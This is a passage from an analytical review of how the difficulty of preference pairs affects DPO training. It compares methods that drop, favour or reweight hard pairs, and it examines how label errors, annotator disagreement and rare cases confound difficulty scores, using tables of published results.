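| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

At a gap of −4, the scoring model has the same confidence as at 4, but it scores the rejected response higher. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), an earlier paper on choosing pairs, cites evidence that preference models' accuracy roughly follows this sigmoid curve. If that holds for the scoring model, a gap of −4 indicates high confidence that the label is reversed, so the pair isn't borderline.

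Qi and colleagues assume well-aligned data, in which no gap is negative. But their selection rule ranks pairs by the signed gap rather than its absolute size, so any pairs with negative gaps come first, starting with the most negative.

Negative gaps seem to be common. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF*, the DPO variant with the correlation of about 0.3 ranked 71% of test pairs correctly, which leaves up to 29% with a negative gap. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which defines its gap differently, also describes pairs whose rejected response starts out more probable than the chosen one. Qi and colleagues keep only the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps. If their scoring model scored the rejected response higher in at least a tenth of all pairs, it would have done so in every pair they kept. The model may be more accurate than that, and they don't report how many gaps were negative.

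The gradient argument has a second weakness. The weight in the table belongs to the scoring model, which isn't trained further. The learner starts DPO with equal weights on all pairs, whatever the scoring model's gap. Each pair's full gradient also depends on how strongly its margin responds to parameter changes, which the gap doesn't measure.

The selected pairs might still train a model well, but the gradient argument doesn't explain why they would. Ranking by the absolute size of the gap, smallest first, would fit the uncertainty argument better, because it would prioritize pairs with nearly equal scores and leave out those where the scoring model gives the rejected response a much higher score.

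## Should hard preference pairs be dropped, favoured or trained differently?

Gao and colleagues discard the pairs they score as hardest, while Qi and colleagues train almost entirely on hard pairs. Both report better models than they get by training on the whole dataset. Other researchers keep the hard pairs and change the loss. The conflicting results need explaining because the experiments are similar. Most train models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, use UltraFeedback and report win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

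### Dropping the hard pairs

Selective DPO, the method of Gao and colleagues, ranks pairs by validation loss, keeps the easiest half and runs ordinary DPO on them. To test whether hard pairs do harm, the team first trained four models on two datasets in three ways: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easy pairs in random order. The easy pairs were the easiest half of UltraFeedback, or the easiest 60% of Argilla, a cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs. Including the hard pairs lowered the win rate for every model on both datasets. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the gain came almost entirely from leaving out the hard pairs.

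They then compared the finished method with DPO on all of UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

| Starting model | Measure | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | win rate | 12.5 | 28.9 |
| Mistral-7B | length-controlled win rate | 15.1 | 27.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | win rate | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | length-controlled win rate | 18.2 | 24.9 |
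| Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 24.1 |

The 9% to 16% gain in the paper's abstract is in percentage points of raw win rate. The length-controlled gains are smaller, at 12.0 and 6.7 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer answers. They also chose to keep 50% after seeing win rates on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts, although a reward model did the judging at that stage. This probably inflates the AlpacaEval figures a little. The gains on Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, are less exposed to this problem.

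Dropping hard pairs can lower mathematics scores. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, Mistral scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues explain that many of the discarded pairs were mathematical and that the model often gave correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower with Selective DPO than with DPO.

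They attribute the harm to the model's limited capacity, arguing that the hardest pairs involve distinctions it is too small to learn. To test this, they trained Qwen models of three sizes on Argilla, from easy pairs to hard, and fitted a parabola to the win rate against the share of data used. The peak came at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. The trend fits their explanation, but it comes from one model family and one small dataset, and a fitted parabola gives a precise-looking peak even when the real curve is nearly flat.

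The obvious rival explanation is label error. Gao and colleagues tested it by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of Argilla. Performance still dropped, and they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because swapping every pair can only help if more than half the labels are wrong. If a quarter of the roughly 2,800 pairs were mislabelled, the swap would correct about 700 and spoil about 2,100, raising the error rate from 25% to 75%. The result is therefore evidence against a majority of errors, but it does little to rule out a large minority.

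A more targeted test swapped the labels only on pairs that a reward model flagged as mislabelled. This raised the win rate by just 0.6 points on Mistral and 0.4 on Llama. The result is better evidence for their view, although the test can only correct errors that the reward model detects.

The printed examples suggest that both explanations are partly right. Those from around the 60% mark, where performance starts to fall, had correct labels and demanding tasks, such as adding a 15-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues describe two of the three printed pairs from the very end of the ranking as wrongly labelled. In one, the prompt asks only for punctuation, which the rejected response supplies, while the chosen response adds an unrequested essay about the Alaskan coast.

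The preferred style can also differ between easy and hard pairs. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response is written in a giggling, childlike voice. In one of the three hardest, the chosen response has much the same voice and the rejected one is "Yes." A model that had learnt from the easy pairs to avoid this voice would have to unlearn that avoidance. The harm was also greater on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than on the cleaner Argilla data.

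### Favouring the hard pairs

Qi and colleagues ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with four datasets. They compared the full set, a random 10%, and the 10% with the smallest implicit reward gaps. GPT-4o judged the answers. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate and then the raw one:

| Dataset | Pairs | Full set | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 385,000 | 17.8 / 16.5 | 16.6 / 15.5 | 17.9 / 16.7 |
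| Skywork | 77,000 | 18.1 / 17.5 | 19.6 / 18.6 | 20.6 / 19.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.4 / 16.8 | 17.5 / 17.5 | 18.4 / 19.5 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 18.7 / 17.9 | 18.6 / 18.1 | 19.9 / 19.4 |

The hardest tenth matched or beat the full set everywhere, but a random tenth also beat the full set on raw win rate for Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow. On Skywork, the random tenth gained 1.0 point over the full set, more than half of the hardest tenth's 1.8-point gain. Some of the benefit therefore came from training on less data, whichever pairs it contained, possibly because a full pass with this recipe trains the model for too long.

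A fairer comparison is between the hardest tenth and the random tenth, where the hardest had a raw win rate 0.8 to 2.0 points higher. With 805 prompts and win rates near 18%, the standard error of a single result is about 1.4 points, so no single difference is convincing. However, the hardest tenth scored higher in every comparison, on both measures.

Qi and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on the same selections and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

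| Dataset | Overall: full | Overall: random | Overall: hardest | Reasoning: full | Reasoning: random | Reasoning: hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.701 | 0.688 | 0.706 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.553 |
| Skywork | 0.781 | 0.719 | 0.759 | 0.835 | 0.634 | 0.614 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.739 | 0.702 | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.689 | 0.690 |
| RLHFlow | 0.756 | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.699 |

Here the full set won overall on three of the four datasets, though the hardest tenth beat the random one every time. (The paper puts the share of cases in which the hard selection beat the full set at over 67.5%. Its table gives 11 of 20.)

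Reasoning accuracy fell on every dataset, most of all on Skywork, where it dropped from 0.835 to 0.614. The random tenth did nearly as badly there, so choosing hard pairs was not the main cause. Skywork's reasoning pairs seem to help only in large numbers. On RLHFlow, the random tenth kept most of the accuracy that the hard tenth lost, so choosing hard pairs did harm.

Qi and colleagues trained reward models on different shares of the hardest SHP pairs. Overall accuracy was 0.628 with the hardest 5% and 0.706 with the hardest 10%, and it peaked at 0.711 with 15%. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the low score at 5%, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs and the 7,700 hardest Skywork pairs were enough to reach 0.759. The hardest 5% contains the pairs with the lowest, probably negative, gaps, and many of those may be label errors. Adding the next 5% would dilute them. A run on a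 random 5% would help to settle this, but Qi and colleagues don't report one.

Length doesn't explain the gains either. The selected Skywork responses were about 7% longer than average, but a reward model trained on the longest pairs had an accuracy of 0.730, compared with 0.759 for one trained on the pairs selected by reward gap.

### Choosing a hard response to reject

The same idea can work within a single prompt. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS* (short for hard preference sampling), generate 100 responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model. The best response is always the chosen one. The rejected response is a random draw that depends on the scores:

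probability of drawing a response = e^(γ × its reward) / sum of e^(γ × reward) over all the rejected responses

A rejected response with a high reward makes a hard pair because it is nearly as good as the chosen one. Suppose one of three rejected responses, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, is sampled with probability proportional to exp(γ × reward). With γ = 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. With γ = 5, the response with reward 2 is sampled 99% of the time, and with γ = −5, the response with reward 0 is sampled just as often.

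In the experiments, γ rises from −5 to 5 during training. The method therefore starts with obviously bad responses and moves on to near misses, which makes it a curriculum despite its name. We can't tell from the main results how much of the benefit comes from the hard responses and how much from the order.

Zou and colleagues prove an upper bound on their method's error that grows in proportion to the number of responses per prompt, while the bound for a loss that ranks all the responses grows with the square of that number. This result also supports the method less than it seems to, because a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error, and the comparison is not with ordinary DPO.

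The experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on two datasets of helpfulness and safety preferences. The baseline was DPO on the easiest possible pair for each prompt, the best response and the worst.

| Measure | HH-RLHF: DPO | HH-RLHF: hard sampling | PKU-SafeRLHF: DPO | PKU-SafeRLHF: hard sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin between chosen and rejected (without β) | 0.35 | 2.72 | −5.44 | −5.36 |
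| Score from a separate reward model | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.417 | 0.407 |
| Judge prefers this method's answer | 14% | 59% | 11% | 56% |

On HH-RLHF, the margin grew a lot while the reward model's scores for new answers stayed the same. Zou and colleagues take a wide margin as a sign of fewer harmful answers, but the margin compares the probabilities of stored responses and doesn't measure what the model writes. It also behaved strangely on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it was 5.73 after training on HH-RLHF and −5.36 after training on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

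The best evidence for the method comes from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model used as a judge. A small human study also supports it. Twenty people rated answers to 30 questions from 1 to 5, and the average ratings were 3.93 for hard sampling, 3.82 for DPO and 3.63 for the starting model.

### Keeping hard pairs but changing the loss

Pang and colleagues agree that hard pairs damage DPO. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap, trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each, and found that win rates fell as the gaps narrowed. But they argue that the pairs still contain something worth learning. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, from wide gaps to narrow ones. It then switches to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs and ignores the rejected ones:

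supervised loss = −(average log-probability of each token in the chosen response)

These pairs are in effect ties, so DPO would train the model to prefer one response for no good reason. Supervised training only needs the chosen response to be decent. In a separate test, DPO on 2,000 tied pairs lowered Llama's raw win rate from 10.2 to 6.3 when both responses had high ratings, and to 7.6 when both had low ones. (Mistral's rose slightly, from 1.2 to 2.4 and 1.9.)

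Pang and colleagues also retested Selective DPO alongside their own method, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Each cell again gives the length-controlled win rate and then the raw one:

| Starting model and data | DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4 / 16.8 | 8.9 / 30.4 | 14.4 / 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1 / 4.7 | 3.9 / 5.5 | 7.7 / 6.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4 / 3.6 | 3.1 / 5.6 | 3.5 / 5.6 |
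| Llama-3-8B, Argilla | 2.9 / 12.2 | 3.6 / 5.2 | 9.2 / 20.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its own responses | 19.5 / 20.3 | 3.3 / 1.1 | 29.5 / 25.6 |

(Another table in the paper gives Selective DPO on Mistral a raw win rate of 3.7, which would put it below DPO.)

MixDPO has the best length-controlled score in every row, but it did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, where Llama-3-8B scored 16.6 against DPO's 20.4. Most of its gain in raw win rate came before the supervised stage, which mainly improved the length-controlled rate. Pang and colleagues say this stage counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overly long answers.

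One control supports their choice of pairs for the supervised stage. They swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, which kept the amounts of DPO and supervised training the same. The win rates fell from 14.4 to 8.7 and from 36.7 to 30.3, almost exactly matching those of Selective DPO.

But supervised training works only when applied to a small share of the data. Raising the threshold to 1 lowered the two rates to 6.5 and 25.5. At 1.5, which sends about half the dataset to the supervised stage, they were 3.8 and 2.6, with the raw rate far below the untrained starting model's 10.2. Pang and colleagues suspect that UltraFeedback's chosen responses aren't good enough to imitate on a large scale. The results seem to show that supervised training does less damage than DPO on tied pairs, rather than that hard pairs in general are good material for it.

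FocalPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, leaves all the pairs in and lowers the weight of those the learner currently gets badly wrong. They start from the finding by Angelica Chen and others, in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs. If so, a large part of each update goes to pairs that will stay wrong. With p = sigmoid(m), the probability that the chosen response wins, their loss is

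FocalPO loss = −p^γ × log p

The factor p^γ reverses the one in the original focal loss, so it shrinks the weight of hard pairs instead of easy ones. Differentiating gives a gradient weight of sigmoid(−m) × p^γ × (1 + γ log p), and Liu and colleagues set γ at 0.05:

| Margin m | DPO weight | FocalPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
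| −8 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

FocalPO mostly limits the influence of pairs the model gets very wrong, much as the capped loss in self-paced learning does. Liu and colleagues describe this as a shift of focus towards pairs that the model already ranks correctly, but the change is milder than that at their setting. The weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2, and a pair at −2 still counts six times as much as a pair at 2.

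The gains are correspondingly modest. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.2 with DPO to 54.7, and the raw win rate rose from 47.5 to 49.8. On Mistral-7B, the two rates rose from 20.6 to 22.5 and from 18.6 to 20.1. The original focal factor, which emphasises misranked pairs, did worse than DPO. However, this test used γ = 1 for the original factor and 0.05 for the reversed one. It therefore shows that strongly emphasising hard pairs hurts performance, but not what effect weaker emphasis would have.

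### Why the answers conflict

The teams disagree partly because they mean different things by "hard", since each uses its own difficulty score. For example, the pair about the barking dog was easy by validation loss but very hard by implicit reward gap. If those two scores were unrelated, about half of the pairs that Qi and colleagues keep would also be in the half that Gao and colleagues keep. None of these papers reports the actual overlap.

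The choice of scoring model may matter more than the formula, since both scores come from the same kind of margin. A sibling model, trained on the dataset itself, will have a high loss on pairs that go against the rest of the data, which include both errors and examples of rare skills. An outside model's preferences come from other data, so a small gap may indicate something the dataset could add to those preferences, but it may equally indicate a mistake. The hard responses in *HPS* carry less of this risk, because the reward model that finds them also ranks the chosen response above them.

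Selective DPO also trains on more data than reward-gap selection, about 30,000 UltraFeedback pairs compared with about 6,000. Sorscher and colleagues' rule of keeping hard examples only when data is abundant can't explain why the results conflict, because both methods select from the same 61,000 pairs, but the difference in the number of updates might. The main results for Selective DPO include no run on a random half of the pairs, so they don't show how much of its gain comes from shorter training.

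Model size explains little here. Both teams ran DPO on models of about 8 billion parameters, and the smallest model in any of these experiments, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, did better with hard pairs than with random ones. If hard pairs hurt because they exceed a model's capacity, that model should have done worst with them, although judging responses may take less capacity than writing them. The models' earlier training could matter more. Qi and colleagues started from a Tülu 3 model that had already had extensive instruction training, while Gao and colleagues used models fine-tuned only on 200,000 conversations from UltraChat. In the retest, the score of the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 20.3 to 1.1 with Selective DPO, but a fall that large looks more like a failed run than an effect of data selection.

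The choice of judge has a large effect on win rates. Gao and colleagues took their DPO figures from the paper that introduced SimPO, a variant of DPO, and Pang and colleagues evaluated the models that team released. For what is probably the same Mistral model, the raw win rate was 12.5 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 4.7 with GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues report 18.6 for their own DPO run on the same data. These differences are larger than many of the gains in dispute. Longer answers may also account for much of Selective DPO's advantage in the retest on Llama-3-8B, where it nearly doubled the raw win rate but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4 to 8.9.

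This evidence better supports removing or down-weighting the hardest pairs than concentrating on them. DPO on tied pairs made Llama worse, training on the hardest 5% of SHP produced a poor reward model, and FocalPO improved results by limiting the weight of badly misranked pairs. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that pairs that are somewhat less hard are worth keeping, at least when difficulty is measured by their score.

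The retest by Pang and colleagues moves towards a direct comparison by using one judge for several methods, but it includes neither reward-gap selection nor a random subset. A decisive experiment would score one dataset with both a sibling model and an outside model. It would then train the same starting model on the easiest, middle and hardest pairs by each score, and on random pairs, using 10% and 50% of the data. Each run would have the same number of updates and a separately tuned learning rate. The experiment would have to test mathematics and safety as well as measure win rates.

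The experiment would also need people to check the labels of the hard pairs, then a second round of training on the corrected labels at several model sizes. If label errors cause the harm, correcting them should remove most of it at every size. If the cause is limited model capacity, the harm should remain after the correction but shrink as the models grow.

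## What can a difficulty score mistake or miss?

A pair can look hard because its label is wrong, because it is the only one of its kind in the dataset, because people disagree about which response is better, or because the model hasn't yet learnt a distinction that it could learn. These causes can all produce the same high loss or negative margin, but they need different treatment.

| Why the pair looks hard | Invented example | What several careful readers would decide | What to do with it |
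|---|---|---|---|
| Label error | The annotator clicked the wrong button, so a correct sum lost to a wrong one | Nearly all reject the label | Swap the label |
| Rare case | The only pair about mixing swimming-pool chemicals | They accept the label, but find no similar pairs | Keep it and collect more |
| Real disagreement | A thorough answer against a brief one | They split | Keep the split, or give the pair less weight |
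| Learnable distinction | One of two similar medical answers misses a drug interaction, as in hundreds of other pairs | They accept the label | Keep training on it |

A real pair can fit more than one row. The third column is what tells the cases apart.

### How many misranked pairs are errors?

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have flipped labels, and a model picks the truly better response 80% of the time, whatever the label. It agrees with the label on 720 of the 900 correctly labeled pairs. It disagrees with the label on 80 of the 100 flipped pairs, because picking the better response there means disagreeing with the label.

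| | Model agrees with the label | Model disagrees (misranked) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Flipped label | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |
| Share flipped | 3% | 31% | 10% |

The misranked pairs have a much higher error rate than the rest, but most of them are still labeled correctly. A developer who drops all 260 loses more than two correctly labeled pairs for every error removed. Swapping their labels instead raises the number of errors from 100 to 200, which is why the label-flipping test by Gao and colleagues gave so little evidence of how many labels were wrong.

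With e for the share of flipped labels and a for the model's accuracy, the share of errors among the misranked pairs is

e × a / [ e × a + (1 − e) × (1 − a) ]

| Flipped labels | Model 70% accurate | Model 80% accurate | Model 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 17% | 32% |
| 10% | 21% | 31% | 50% |
| 20% | 37% | 50% | 69% |

Mislabeled pairs make up most of the pairs a model misranks only when the labels are wrong more often than the model is. With a mediocre model and fairly clean data, most misranked pairs are therefore probably labeled correctly.

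The size of the margin helps identify mislabeled pairs if it reflects how likely the model is to be right. Suppose that, for a margin m, sigmoid(m) is the probability before seeing the label that the chosen response is better, and that 10% of labels are flipped. A pair with a margin of −1 then has a 23% chance of being mislabeled, compared with 45% at −2 and 86% at −4. This is a reason to remove only the pairs with the most negative margins, although a DPO-trained model's margins may not be calibrated this way.

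A second judge can also help separate label errors from good pairs. Suppose it is also right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the model's. Of the 80 errors and 180 good pairs that the model misranks, it will reject the labels of 64 errors and 36 good pairs. Errors then make up 64% of the pairs that both reject. But two language models often make the same mistakes, so the gain is probably smaller.

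The main calculation also assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes. But people make mistakes most often when two responses are close in quality, and models find those pairs difficult too. A model trained on the dataset can also learn the dataset's recurring errors, and the mislabeled pairs would then look easy.

### What audits of preference data have found

Many labels in published safety datasets are unsuitable for training a model to refuse, but few of them are errors under the annotators' own rules. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify every response in two such datasets as safe or unsafe. It classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe, and 87.2% of the rejected responses in the single-turn part of HH-RLHF as safe.

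The labelling rules explain both figures. PKU-SafeRLHF marks the safer of two responses as chosen, even when both are harmful. In one pair, a user asks how to hide a number plate in order to steal petrol. The chosen response discusses where to hide the plate, and the rejected one offers no help. In HH-RLHF, the rejected response is often just less helpful. When a user asks for a senator's home address, the chosen response is willing to help and the rejected one politely declines.

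Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. Their published percentages are enough to work out the other combinations by subtraction:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| unsafe | unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| safe | safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| unsafe | safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

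Only about 0.3% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, or roughly 130, rank an unsafe response above a safe one, although its labels have been described as effectively inverted. The large groups are pairs in which both responses are harmful or both are harmless. Training on two harmful responses can make one of them more likely, and training on two harmless ones teaches helpfulness or style rather than safety.

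The judge, GPT-4o-mini, probably missed some harmful responses. Two of the researchers labelled 200 model outputs by hand and found harm in 13 of the 100 it had passed as safe, while only one of the 100 it had flagged was harmless. If the judge made similar mistakes on HH-RLHF, the true share of safe rejected responses is somewhat below 87.2%.

A difficulty score could miss this kind of mismatch. If annotators consistently prefer the more helpful response, a sibling model trained on their labels learns that rule and gives the pair about the senator a low validation loss. The pair looks easy, so a filter that drops only hard pairs keeps it.

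General-purpose datasets are harder to audit because they have no simple test such as whether a response is safe. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to score both responses in each pair from five open datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The exception was a dataset of code, where faults such as syntax errors are easier to spot.

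Djuhera and colleagues treat the remaining pairs as potentially misaligned, but a disagreement rate of 20–30% could mean that anywhere from none to a quarter of the labels are wrong, depending on the reward model's accuracy. A reward model that is 80% accurate would disagree with 20% of the labels if all of them were correct, and with 30% if about 17% were wrong. For a model that is 90% accurate, the same disagreement rates would mean that 12.5% and 25% of the labels are wrong.

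Even a correct preference label may contain no information about safety. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, asked clinicians to choose between two answers to a medical question and also to rate each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria. They analysed 5,168 comparisons:

| Criterion | Preferred answer rated no higher | Of these, rated lower |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 46.0% | 4.0% |
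| Accuracy | 39.0% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 45.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 41.5% | 2.4% |

The last column is also a share of all comparisons. In 19.8% of comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of these criteria. Most cases in the middle column are ties, and two harmless answers should tie on harmlessness, so the clinicians weren't necessarily choosing badly. Length, clarity and completeness predicted their choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, though the two groups of features overlap heavily. A model trained on such preferences would learn a mixture of medical quality and presentation, and its difficulty scores would measure how well it predicts that mixture.

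### When people disagree

Many methods for cleaning labels assume that every item has one true answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) explains that using annotator agreement to measure an item's difficulty relies on the same assumption. But some disagreement remains even after collecting more ratings, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found for judgments of whether one sentence follows from another (cited in *What Majority Labels Hide*, 2026).

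Annotator disagreement is common in preference data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in *Diverging Preferences*. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting disputes in which every preference was slight. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

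The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the causes, often more than one per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Mistakes in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. Safety also caused disputes. In one pair, the user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one response refused while the other took up the idea with enthusiasm. In 20% of the MultiPref disputes, both responses were refusals, which suggests that people who agree that a model should refuse may still disagree about how.

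Pairs that annotators dispute don't always look hard. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called a tie, and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses. A developer using that gap as a difficulty score would treat many of the most disputed pairs as fairly easy.

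Other scores do pick up some of the disagreement. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on the majority labels of three collections of offensive posts and computed the confidence score from *Dataset Cartography* for each post. Confidence was lower on posts with more disagreement, and its correlation with agreement was 0.37 to 0.45. Low confidence is the usual sign of a label error, so a filter built on it would remove many posts that people read differently. But agreement accounts for only 14–20% of the variation in confidence, so low confidence usually has other causes too.

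Anand and colleagues also trained a model to predict each annotator's own label. On the posts where the first classifier had low confidence in the majority label, the new model was more confident about the minority's labels than the majority's. They conclude that these hard posts contain something a model can learn. Part of this result is expected, though, because they had selected posts where a model's predictions already leaned away from the majority.

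Dropping disputed items also changes whose opinions the model learns. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected ratings of 1,761 responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. The team then trained seven models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways:

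| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All of them, separately | 0.242 |
| The average for each response | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| The first rater's only | 0.146 |
| Only those on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping only unanimous ratings did worst by far, but raters gave identical scores to only about one response in seven, so that training set was probably much smaller. Using the average rating did much better than using the first rater's, and this comparison is fairer because both give one rating per response. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement contains useful information, but averaging also cancels random noise, so the result would look similar if much of the disagreement were carelessness. There is a strong case here against discarding disputed ratings, but it is still unclear why averaging them helps.

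According to *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), majority labels match the opinions of White annotators more closely than those of Black annotators, who are under-represented in typical annotator pools. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, argues that treating disagreement as noise silences minorities, above all in judgements of toxicity and safety. Replacing annotators with a reward model doesn't avoid the problem, because *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently favour the opinions of some social groups over others.

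Some annotators really are careless, so keeping every dissenting vote would also keep their mistakes. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to separate real disagreement from carelessness. If people from one group regularly disagree with everyone else in the same way, the method keeps their labels, and it removes those that look like noise. It recovered the true labels better than standard methods did, but on synthetic data, where the true labels are known. The method also needs individual votes, which most preference datasets don't publish. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who scored that version for difficulty was working with data that had already been filtered.

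### Rare cases

Rare but correct examples are the hardest to tell from errors, because there is nothing similar to compare them with. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows why a learner should often fit such examples anyway.

He treats a dataset as a mixture of many types of case, a few common and most rare. In a sample of n examples, some types will appear exactly once. If such a type makes up about 1/n of all cases, it is likely to come up again, so learning its label is worthwhile. If it is far rarer than that, learning its label is almost useless. A single example doesn't show how common its type is, so a learner that skips one-off examples to avoid the useless ones will also skip the useful ones.

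Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types, where the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. Each of these that a learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error rate. With ten possible labels, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a learner that fits none of these examples has an error rate about 7 points higher.

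The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a mislabelled example belongs to a common type, the others of its type reveal the mistake. If it is the only one of its type, its label is still the best available guess as long as labels are usually right. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, adds that memorising errors can do harm when there are many, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. Its application to language models is especially doubtful, because Feldman's model assumes that the label of one type is hard to guess from the others, whereas a pretrained language model has usually been trained on something relevant to any preference pair.

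Still, the theory suggests that a filter based on validation loss could remove useful examples. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model gets it right after training on that example but probably wouldn't have without it. The sibling model used to compute validation loss hasn't trained on the pair, so Gao and colleagues' filter would tend to remove examples that the learner has to memorise. In safety data, these might include an unusual kind of poisoning or a threat phrased in a minority dialect.

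Measuring how strongly an example affects the model's prediction on that same example doesn't separate mislabelled examples from useful rare ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that both have a large effect of this kind. The useful ones also improve the prediction on at least one test example, but this can only be seen if the test set contains a similar case. Test sets are samples too, so they often miss the same rare types.

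Comparing a suspicious pair with similar pairs in the dataset takes less work. If fifty similar pairs have the opposite preference, the label is probably wrong. If there are no similar pairs, the label can't be checked against the data, and someone has to read the pair.

### Effects that no single example shows

Even if every pair's score is right, scoring pairs one at a time can't detect some properties of the dataset as a whole.

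The simplest thing a difficulty score can miss is the mix of tasks. Djuhera and colleagues built a new dataset from the five they had audited, at first by keeping pairs with good prompts whose chosen response had a fairly high reward, and a higher one than the rejected response. This selection changed the mix. Compared with TuluDPO, the largest source, the share of questions seeking information fell from 48.6% to 28.5% and the share of reasoning tasks from 19.0% to 5.8%. (Another part of the paper puts the first share in TuluDPO at 38%, so the fall may be smaller.) Training on the 170,000 selected pairs gave a slightly higher average score across 14 benchmarks than training on TuluDPO, but lower scores for following instructions and writing code.

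The team then added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, followed by 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs whose prompts were only of average quality. The table shows the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama:

| Training data | Following instructions | Code (HumanEval) | Average of 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 80.4 | 67.2 | 54.0 |
| First selection, 170,000 pairs | 79.4 | 65.6 | 54.2 |
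| With more mathematics and code, 187,000 pairs | 80.2 | 68.1 | 55.4 |
| With 3,000 more general pairs, 190,000 pairs | 81.1 | 69.1 | 56.0 |

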